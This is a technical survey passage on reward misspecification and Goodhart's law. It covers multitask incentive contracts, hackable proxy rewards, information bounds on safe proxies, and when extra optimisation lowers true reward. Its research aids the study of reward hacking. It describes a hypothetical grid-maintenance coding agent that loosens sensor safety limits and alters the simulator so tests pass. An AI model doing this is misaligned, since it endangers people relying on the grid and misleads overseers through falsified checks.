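### Tasks that compete and tasks that support each other

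Economists met the same question earlier, in contracts that reward only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the tests. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure with some error, and higher-order thinking, which it can't measure at all. The best rate of pay for measured results is

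α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C is the teacher's personal cost of effort, and its subscripts mark second derivatives. The important one is C₁₂, which measures how much harder (or, if negative, easier) effort on one task makes effort on the other. The teacher's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the measurement noise.

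The numerator accounts for the effect on the omitted task. Teachers in the model teach some higher-order thinking unpaid, up to the point where they would rather not do more. If paid work on basic skills increases by one unit, unpaid work on higher-order thinking changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂ units. Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the school, C₂₂ is 1 and the teacher does not mind risk. If C₁₂ is 0.5, each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking, and the best rate of pay is 0.5. If C₁₂ is −0.5, each unit adds half a unit of higher-order thinking, and the best rate is 1.5. Rewarding the measured task is then better than it would be if the other task did not exist. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and higher-order thinking is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, so the school should pay teachers less for higher scores.

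The extreme case of competition resembles Theorem 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor who divides one stock of attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and qualities like courtesy and care with details, which the owner can't. A job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all attention into punctuality. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

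This solution relies on the contractor in the model being willing to do a certain amount of work without extra pay and to divide it as the owner asks. A trained system may lack this willingness, and a system that acts only on its proxy has none. The KL penalty in the language-model recipe is a rough equivalent. Somewhat like the teacher's personal cost of effort, it can maintain behaviour that the reward model does not reward.

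Employers can also protect an unmeasured feature by changing who controls it or who gains from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that one teacher could teach basic skills and another higher-order thinking, so that a bonus for test scores would not draw effort away from higher-order thinking. They also observe that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. In their account, franchisees look after the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, even though no contract measures it, whereas a salaried manager with a strong sales bonus might run it down. The pattern fits their model but may have other explanations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the AI equivalent of ownership is giving a system the reward that comes from the final results of the activity it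 takes part in. They add that doing this is already the central difficulty of alignment, so the restaurant remedy does not transfer easily.

Tasks can also support each other through the result they jointly produce. Balmaceda (2016), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, studies an employer who sees only one overall measure of performance. The measure has no separate term for any task, but, unlike in the teaching example, every task affects it. If the tasks are complements, effort on one raises the gain from effort on the others, and no contract will lead a worker who is responsible for all of them to work hard on some and neglect the rest. A reward for a final result can thus cover features it doesn't name, provided the result depends on them.

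Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the noise in the measure, and its distortion, which is the extent to which it rewards the wrong mix of tasks. In a simple version of such a model, each unit of effort on task i raises true value by d_i and the measure by m_i, and each task costs the worker half the square of the effort spent on it. With no risk, the best contract based on the measure achieves a share cos²θ of the greatest possible surplus, where θ is the angle between the vectors d and m. If four tasks are equally valuable and the measure counts only two of them, with equal weight, the share is one half.

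In that model the omitted tasks get no effort, but the contract doesn't take effort away from them, because work on one task doesn't make another harder. The employer gets half the possible gain, and so is better off than without a contract. The contract does harm only if the rate of pay is more than twice the best rate. The extra work then costs more than it is worth, even though the measure counts only valuable tasks.

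### When it is right to bet on the likeliest reward

Leaving out a feature can also be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Suppose designers know that only one of two features matters, either x (50.1% probability) or y (49.9%). They can't find out which, and x + y can be at most 10. Putting everything into x has an expected value of 5.01, while an even split has 5.00. Maximising a proxy that omits y therefore gives the highest expected value, even though it drives y to 0.

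If harm means a true utility below 3, the policy with the higher expected value does harm with a probability of 49.9%. The even split never does harm, because it gives 5 whichever feature turns out to matter. For someone whose first concern is to prevent harm, a gain of 0.01 in expected value is a poor reason to omit y.

The case for putting everything into x also depends on constant returns. If value is the square root of the amount of the feature that matters, the best division is about 5.02 of x and 4.98 of y, with an expected value of about 2.24, against 1.58 for putting everything into x. Even with constant returns, a mixture can be better if the features interact. If some feasible state had 7 of both, it would be worth 7 whichever feature mattered, but a system that maximised only the likeliest reward would not choose it. In that case the designers should maximise the probability-weighted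 sum of the two rewards.

Even the weighted sum helps only if the true reward is among the candidates and is given a reasonably high probability. That is doubtful when the true reward is complicated and the learning method favours simple functions. If the system could learn more about which reward is right, it would lose that chance by committing early to one candidate.

### How hard it is to build a harmful near miss

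According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the post *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth tried to find a simple model in which optimising something close to the true objective gives worse results than not optimising at all, and found this surprisingly difficult. If the proxy is the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the options with the highest proxy scores tend to be high in both the noise and the objective, so increasing the proxy still helps on average.

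Wentworth's own model uses the old story of Soviet nail factories, which officials judged by the number of nails they made and which produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines changes only the number, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to use. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so the count is a poor guide to which mould to use. Even then, choosing a mould to increase the count need not cause harm. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to be making nails that are too big as too small, and if they are too big, a smaller mould improves both number and size.

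*Constructing Goodhart* argues that the harm arises because people have already improved the system before the proxy is optimised. Managers quickly make any change that helps one target without hurting another, so most real systems are near the Pareto frontier. Wentworth writes that optimising a proxy from there will harm all the other objectives, which is a little too strong, since Pareto optimality guarantees only that at least one of them gets worse. He also notes that true value may rise at first, for instance in a factory whose perfectionism keeps output too low. The argument supports Actual Balance for systems that people have tuned for a long time, but gives much less reason to expect harm in a new system with a lot of slack.

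Readers of the post offered simpler constructions. One took x + y as the true value and x as the proxy, with the world confined to the circle x² + y² = 2. Maximising the proxy moves the world from x = y = 1, where the true value is 2, to x = √2 and y = 0, where it is about 1.41. Wentworth replied that x would look like a good proxy only if the interior of the circle were also feasible, since increasing x there usually helps until the path reaches the edge. Another reader suggested approximating e^(−x²) by the first few terms of its Taylor series. The true function and the two-term approximation, 1 − x², are both highest at 0, so maximising the approximation is harmless. The three-term version, 1 − x² + x⁴/2, is more accurate near 0 but more dangerous to maximise, because it grows without limit as x grows while the true function falls towards its worst value.

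Cross and colleagues study the worst case, and their results are much bleaker. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit takes expected true utility to its lowest possible value, whatever the initial probabilities of the states and whatever method concentrates probability on high-scoring states. Their simplest model has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and training ensures that proxy and true utility differ on at most a given share of them. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as the proxy can be wrong about a single state. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy that matches people's values for the other three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 leads the system to choose the crash.

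If people give several states the perfect value of 1, and true utility takes at least three different values, a proxy can be catastrophic only if it gets every perfect state and at least one other state wrong. With 50 perfect states among 1,000, for example, a proxy with at most 50 errors can't be catastrophic, because at least one way of optimising it doesn't end in the worst state, though other ways may. This protection disappears in a continuous world. However rarely training lets the proxy differ from true utility by more than a small tolerance, Cross and colleagues can construct a catastrophic proxy by adding a spike at the worst state that is narrow enough for the sampling to miss almost entirely.

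These results don't contradict Wentworth's. He asks what typically happens when a proxy is slightly wrong, while they concern whether some slightly wrong proxy leads to disaster. Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked proxy is unnatural. Estimating how likely such a proxy is would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. They consider assuming that simpler functions are more probable, but simplicity depends on the choice of reference computer, which can make the probability of a given proxy arbitrarily large or small.

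Their model also contains regions that are safe for any proxy that counts every feature, which they call "sturdy" and regard as unnatural. In the simplest, each feature has its own maximum and raising one never requires lowering another, so a single state maximizes every feature and every complete proxy leads to it. If a proxy omits a feature in such a region, the system gains nothing by lowering that feature, but it has no incentive to raise it either.

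A limit on how much the omitted feature can add to true utility gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose true utility is the proxy plus a term h for the omitted feature, and h always lies between 0 and H. At the state that maximises the proxy, true utility is at least the proxy score, which is at least as high there as in any other state. In any other state, true utility exceeds the proxy score by at most H. So the ideal proxy loss is at most H, however hard the system optimises. In the happiness and beauty example, H is about 4.25 and the ideal loss is 2.40. The limit has to hold in every state the system can reach, including those that nobody sampled when estimating it.

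## Whether a simplified reward can be safe in every case

Designers might want a stronger guarantee than a limit on the loss, namely that a proxy that leaves something out never favours a worse policy over a better one. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such proxies exist, and they almost never do if the system can choose among all policies. But a proxy can fail this test without doing any serious damage. A 2026 result gives the amount of information a proxy needs to avoid a much more severe kind of failure.

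### Hackable pairs and the cleaning robot

Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward and the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable. The definition has no threshold for harm, so a tiny drop in true reward from an excellent policy to a slightly worse one is enough to make the pair hackable.

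Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight such policies. A reward assigns a number to each room, and a policy's total reward is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans. The last row of the table is an addition to their examples.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Two policies that show it |
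|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | None |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | Attic alone: proxy 1, true 1. Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | None |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 3 |
| [1, 2, 2.5] | [0, 2, 2.5] | Yes | Kitchen alone: proxy 2.5, true 2.5. Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 3 |

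The first proxy, [1, 1, 0], leaves out the kitchen but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A policy that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the other two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. Neglecting the kitchen lowers the true reward by at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall overall.

Skalse and colleagues give a rule of thumb that omissions are fine if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail in the proxy. The last row shows that this is not quite enough. The attic is worth less than either of the other rooms, but the proxy values of those two differ by only 0.5, so the attic's value of 1 is enough to reverse their order. If the proxy has the right values for the rooms it includes, the omitted rooms together must be worth no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores.

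"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" also defines a stricter relation called simplification. A simplification must give equal scores to at least two policies that the true reward scores differently, while keeping every existing tie and never reversing a ranking. The safe proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have equal true reward but score 1 and 0. A reward given only when all three rooms are clean is a simplification, but it scores the other seven policies equally, so it is of little use for teaching a robot that hasn't yet cleaned the whole house.

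### What randomised policies change

Suppose the robot can also act at random, as language models do when they sample a reply. One policy cleans only the kitchen. Another cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. The kitchen policy has a true reward of 1 and scores 0 on the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The random policy has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy score of about 0.33. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy score but halves the true reward, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

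The same construction works in general. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Choosing between these two at random at the start, with suitable probabilities, gives any level of reward in between. Any other policy π therefore has the same true reward as one such mixture and the same proxy reward as one, though the two mixtures may differ. For example, cleaning only the kitchen has the same true reward as a one-third chance of cleaning everything, but the same proxy reward as a zero chance. Whenever the two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than π on one reward and worse on the other, as the one-in-six policy is. The two mixtures must therefore always coincide for an unhackable pair, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

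That argument needs policies that make one random choice and stick to it. For policies that choose afresh in each state, Skalse and colleagues use visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is linear, because each visit adds the same reward whatever else the policy does. Each policy is thus a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function gives a direction in which value rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, there are small moves from any interior point that go forward along one and backward along the other. For the robot, the visit counts reduce to the probability of cleaning each room. If these change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the score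 on [1, 1, 0] rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and the true reward drops from 1.5 to 1.4.

Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open region, meaning that one can vary some policy slightly in every direction and stay within the set. On any such set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically unless one of the rewards is constant. The theorem covers every environment with finitely many states and actions and, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, does not require features to compete for resources. It still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly the best possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, since both sets contain open regions.

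A constant proxy is safe because no change in policy can raise it, but for the same reason the system can't learn anything from it. The other exception, identical rankings, can hold even when the proxy leaves out a feature. Suppose the robot's mop always does the bedroom and the kitchen in one run. The proxy [1, 2, 0] then gives every policy its true reward, although it has no term for the kitchen, because the bedroom's score includes the kitchen's value and the robot can't clean one without the other. If the robot learns to clean them separately, the proxy will no longer rank policies correctly.

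For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe simplification exists. Given any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually turn the true reward's direction towards its opposite, avoiding constant rewards. They stop when a strict ranking between two policies first becomes a tie, before any ranking has reversed, and use the reward at that point as the proxy. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, which is why [1, 1, 0] worked at first. The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the one a designer has written may still be unsafe.

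Trained neural networks fall between these cases. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and reply, so the policies it can represent cannot fill an open region of the space of all policies, and the main theorem does not strictly cover them. Skalse and colleagues have no general answer for infinite sets of policies without an open region. They give one such set that allows a simplification and a similar one where the same simplification fails.

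### From a possible bad change to an actual one

If a pair is hackable, a bad change exists, but training may not make it, and it may be small. Suppose the randomising robot is trained on [1, 1, 0] and starts out cleaning each room half the time. If training follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, the probabilities of cleaning the attic and the bedroom rise to 1, and the probability for the kitchen stays at 0.5. True reward rises from 1.5 to 2.5, even though the pair is hackable.

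A rough measure of a proxy's danger is how often a small change that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. If all directions of change are equally likely, this happens about 20% of the time for [1, 1, 0], about 30% for [1, 0, 0], and about 3% for a proxy that omits one of 100 equally important rooms in a house. The definition of hackability doesn't reflect these differences, because all three proxies are hackable.

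Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats both rewards symmetrically. A complicated policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable, but it does no damage if training never finds it. In their example, a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They suggest counting only differences in true reward above some size ε, or weighting each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

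Skalse and colleagues draw a stronger practical conclusion than these caveats allow, writing that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable is well supported, since a learned reward will hardly ever rank all policies exactly as people would. But showing that they cannot be safely optimized requires evidence about which changes training makes and how much harm those changes do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, rejects a more general version of this inference. It argues that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, so "incompleteness alone does not establish an unsafe specification". That seems right as a reading of the theorem. Skalse and colleagues also recommend using learned rewards to train a policy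 in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, which is good advice even if most hackable proxies turn out to be harmless.

### A lower bound on information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set a threshold that a slightly worse policy would not cross. Their result concerns rewards that score outcomes but not the actions that led to them. True utility assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy reward before anyone knows which outcomes the AI will be able to cause. The AI then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

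The result uses four quantities:

- **Contemporary value**, V₀, is the highest expected true utility of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about what people want. An untrained neural network in control of a humanoid robot is such a policy. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but benign.
- **Primordial value**, V̄, is the highest expected true utility that results when a fully informed AI maximises a reward function that contains no information about what people want, such as an untrained reward model. The standard deviation of true utility in that case is σ̄.
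- **The safety threshold**, V†, is a fixed level between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Harm, which they call catastrophe, means expected true utility below V†.
- **Attainability** is the probability that an AI trying to bring about a particular outcome can do so, averaged over the environments it might face.

Marklund and colleagues think that in realistic cases the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. An extremely capable robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, while an untrained one could do hardly any damage. This gap is an assumption about the world that the theorem does not prove.

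To measure what the proxy contains, they use mutual information, I(true; proxy), which is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about true utility. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, whether as code, comparisons or written rules, the message must have at least this many bits. The theorem states that if expected true utility is at least V†, then

I(true; proxy) ≥ (1 / highest attainability of any outcome) × d_KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

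Here d_KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. The theorem also assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes the AI can attain.

### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof through a toy case with an infinite list of outcomes, where safe outcomes are worth 1 and unsafe ones are worth 0. Each outcome has, say, a 0.01 probability of being safe and a 0.001 probability of being attainable. Policies are linked to outcomes so that a policy picked blindly is safe much more often than an outcome picked blindly. The contemporary value is then high, while the primordial value is 0.01.

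Equivalently, suppose every outcome gets a random label from 1 to 1,000, and then one label is drawn. The AI can attain only the outcomes with that label, and it pursues the one with the highest proxy score. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw, so for each of the 1,000 labels, the highest-scoring outcome has to be a good one.

Each first choice has a price. Without any information about true utility it would be safe with a probability of 0.01. To make it safe half the time, the proxy needs at least

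d_KL(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

Because outcomes are independent, the proxy's information about one label doesn't help with another, so the amounts needed for each label add up to about 2,330 bits. Concentrating the information on a few labels doesn't reduce the total. The KL divergence is convex, so for a given average level of safety the total is lowest when every label gets the same share.

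The bound in the toy case applies to expected true utility, which is an average over environments. A proxy with 2.33 bits could be safe half the time under one label and fail under the other 999. If the AI faced that one label, the proxy would do as well as a complete plan. The bound is also only a necessary condition, so a proxy with many bits can still be unsafe if they are the wrong ones.

### How large the bound is

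The size of the bound depends on its inputs. The table applies the formula with a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of V̄ + σ̄/2.

| Baseline | Highest attainability | Least information | In storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a thousand | About 2,330 bits | About 290 bytes |
| 0.01 | One in a million | About 2.3 million bits | About 290 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | About 2.3 billion bits | About 290 megabytes |
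| 0.01 | One in a trillion | About 2.3 trillion bits | About 290 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | One in a million | About 165 million bits | About 21 megabytes |

Attainability affects the bound far more than anything else does, and the bound is discouraging only if attainability is tiny. Lowering attainability by a factor of a thousand multiplies the bound by a thousand, whereas lowering the baseline from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ multiplies it by only about 70. An answer to an "A or B?" question carries at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them for the second row, which is expensive but possible, and at least 2.3 trillion for the fourth, which is not possible.

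Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An outcome here is the complete record of everything the agent will observe, including prompts, data and test logs. Describing one record might take terabytes, and the chance that the agent can bring about that exact record is tiny. They reason that a contingency plan would need perhaps millions or billions of these records, which is more data than anyone could specify.

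The last step fits the paper's formula only in an extreme case. The number of bits each branch needs depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in 10¹⁰⁰ were safe, a branch would need about 165 bits with a threshold of 0.5. It would need terabytes only if safe outcomes were so rare that finding one required specifying nearly every detail of the record. This seems unlikely, because most details of a test log don't matter to anyone. With a billion branches at 2.33 bits each, the bound is 290 megabytes, which is a lot of human judgement but much less than a billion terabytes.

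The same example does show how an incomplete proxy could go wrong. The proxy counts power outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator to make the tests pass. The risk of a serious blackout rises while the score improves. Marklund and colleagues concede that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

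### Outcomes that resemble one another

The assumption that true utilities are independent is the least realistic part of the model. It implies that learning how bad one blackout is reveals nothing about the next, and that utility cannot depend on features that outcomes share. In the models of the earlier sections, a few weights fix the value of every state, so a designer who knows that true utility is x + 2y can calculate the utility of infinitely many outcomes. In this model, the designer has to learn the utility of each outcome separately.

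The accuracy tests of Cross and colleagues are pessimistic because they too count errors state by state. Their railway junction would have about a million settings with 20 switches, but a designer would not normally teach an AI the value of each setting separately. A single rule against sending two trains onto the same track covers all the crashes, if the AI applies it as intended.

Marklund and colleagues reply with their Theorem 2. They assume that outcomes fall into groups, with true utility constant within each group and independent between groups. An AI can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all beyond it. The bound keeps its form, but it uses the attainability of a group instead of the attainability of a single outcome. A group's attainability is the probability that the AI can reach some outcome in it. They acknowledge that real preferences are unlikely to have exactly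 this structure.

They then argue that grouping hardly helps. They reason that if similar outcomes are equally attainable, the AI can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them, so a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome and the bound does not change.

This depends on the outcomes in a group being either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The probability that at least one outcome in a group of 1,000 is attainable is then about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,330. With a million outcomes in each group, the probability is about 63% and the bound is less than 4 bits. The true figure lies somewhere between these cases, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

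For the energy grid, a broad group such as "every household keeps its power" contains an enormous number of possible records. An AI that can't produce one of them can easily produce another, so the group's attainability should be high. The bound uses the highest attainability of any group, so a single group that the AI can always reach would lower it to 2.33 bits. The theorem would then no longer easily rule out a safe proxy, though one might still be hard to write. The worry is that the records in such a broad group may not all have the same value. For example, households also keep their power for a while if the AI has loosened the safety limits. Separating those records from the good ones makes the groups narrower, and how many such distinctions matter is an empirical question about people's values and the AI's options.

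Marklund and colleagues also limit how far the result applies to present systems. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Once deployed, such a system isn't explicitly maximising any reward, and Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when it is safe.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since changed their reference points. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses baseline value and orthogonal value. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the AI and people carry on as before, and orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The distance between the two gives a scale for harm. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things below the baseline but still very far from the orthogonal value. Unlike Neth's ideal loss, the new definitions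 don't compare an AI with the best possible outcome, nor do they compare it with the worst possible one, which only a malicious AI would seek. The baseline is also closer to what most people mean by harm than the contemporary value is, since it compares the world with the AI to the world without it, rather than to one with an untrained AI.

### What a poor proxy can do with little optimisation

The information bound applies to an AI that maximises its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) shows that a restrained AI can do better than the contemporary value with almost no information. Its reference policy is a random choice among the policies that look best in the absence of information. The AI maximises the same objective as in the language-model recipe, but with a weight λ on the proxy instead of the weight β on the KL penalty, so a larger λ means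 more optimisation pressure. If some of the policies in the random choice are better than others, then for any number of bits K, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits and a value of λ at which expected true utility exceeds V₀.

The proof builds the proxy as η · (true utility) + random noise, where η is a small positive number. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so its effect cancels out on average, while the η term favours better policies. At λ = 0, expected true utility rises at a rate equal to η times the average variance in true utility among the starting policies, which is positive whenever those policies differ in true utility.

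The gain can be very small. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the proxy contains less than a thousandth of a bit of information about true utility. Expected true utility starts at 0.5 and at first rises by about 0.001 for each unit of λ.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable proxy exists. That proxy's errors must be independent of true utility and average out to zero, and the errors of a proxy that leaves out a relevant feature need not meet these conditions. If the proxy counts outages and loosening the safety limits always reduces the count, the proxy errs in favour of looser limits in every environment. Whether a little optimisation helps then depends on whether the agent finds real repairs or looser limits first.

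## How the amount of optimisation changes the outcome

Marklund and colleagues' theorem guarantees a gain only for some small amount of optimisation. Optimising the same proxy harder can undo the gain. Researchers have offered two formal explanations. In one, training reaches the limits of what the system can do and has to change direction. In the other, stronger selection favours outputs whose high scores are mostly due to error.

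### Where the path turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, follow Skalse and colleagues in treating each policy as a point given by its visit counts and each reward as a direction. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. They measure the difference between a proxy and the true reward by the angle between their directions, after removing the parts that no change of policy can affect. An angle of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

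Suppose training always takes the steepest route up the proxy. From a point inside the polytope, it moves straight in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises if that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving in this direction may lower true reward.

Suppose a robot makes x cleaning passes over a kitchen and y over a bedroom. Every pass is worth 1, so true utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only kitchen passes. The angle between the two rewards is 45°. The robot starts with 3 passes over each room and has 10 units of battery.

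- If a kitchen pass takes 2 units and a bedroom pass takes 1, training first uses the spare battery to raise x to 3.5, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.5. After that, each extra kitchen pass costs two bedroom passes. The robot ends with 5 kitchen passes, no bedroom passes and a true utility of 5, which is worse than at the start.
- If a kitchen pass takes 1 unit and a bedroom pass takes 2, training raises x to 4 and true utility to 7. Each bedroom pass given up then pays for two kitchen passes, and the robot ends with 10 kitchen passes and a true utility of 10.

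Both cases have the same proxy, the same omission and the same angle between the proxy and the true reward. Only the slope of the face differs. In two dimensions, the true reward can fall as the proxy rises along a face only if that angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face, which is about 27° in the first case and 63° in the second.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, along the steepest route, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases, so the path bends further and further from the proxy's direction. They use this to explain why more optimisation makes a fall in true reward more likely.

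### How often true reward fell

To find out how common such falls are, they generated small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and another random reward. They optimised the proxy in two ways, both of which start with a random policy and gradually make it follow the proxy more strictly.

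As optimisation of the proxy increased, true reward fell below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Karwowski and colleagues call the phenomenon pervasive, which seems too strong when there was no fall in about four cases out of five. Most falls were also small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, the average fall was roughly 1% to 3% of the range between the worst and best policies. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

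These proxies are random blends, but a designer chooses which features to include, so 19.3% doesn't estimate how often incomplete rewards go wrong in practice. A fall from the peak can also end at or above the starting state.

### Stopping before the turn

Neth's complaint about convergence results was that they do not indicate how much optimisation is too much. Karwowski and colleagues can give an answer if the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first step for which

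(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖proxy‖

where distance is measured between visit counts and ‖proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's direction. Beyond this point, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall. Before it, none would. If each step gains less per unit of distance than the one before, the rule also picks the policy on the path with the best worst case.

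In the robot example, with θ = 45°, the right-hand side is about 0.71. Moving along the first face gains only 0.45 per unit of distance, so training stops at the peak of 6.5. The second face gives 0.89, so training continues to 10, the best outcome. If the designer is less sure and sets θ to 70°, the right-hand side rises to 0.94, and training also stops at the second face, with a true utility of 7 instead of 10.

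The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but the loss from stopping too early was often large.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | about 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | about 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random environment | about 10% | about 0.1% |

The guarantee also depends on θ. If the designer underestimates this angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements of true reward. Estimating θ is harder when the proxy leaves out a feature nobody has noticed, because the people making the estimate are likely to leave it out too.

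### Errors with light and heavy tails

The second explanation comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which writes the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. The paper examines the outcome under the standard recipe for language models as β, the weight of the KL penalty, becomes smaller. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are under the reference policy. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

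They prove that if true utility V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make expected true utility arbitrarily high. For example, let V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4. With score U = V + X and penalty weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales. For normal variables this changes only the means, moving V's to 1/β and X's to 4/β, at a KL divergence of 2.5/β². With β = 1, mean true utility rises by 1 and mean error by 4. With β = 0.1, they rise by 10 and 40. Four-fifths of the improvement in the score is error, but the rest is true utility, so in this example more optimisation always increases true utility.

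If X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed bell curve that Kwa and colleagues use as their illustration, an error above 100 has a probability of about one in a million. A policy could make errors above some threshold t appear with probability 1/t^0.8 and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Average error | KL divergence |
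|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | about 3.8 | about 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | about 9.5 | about 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | about 24 | about 0.0005 |

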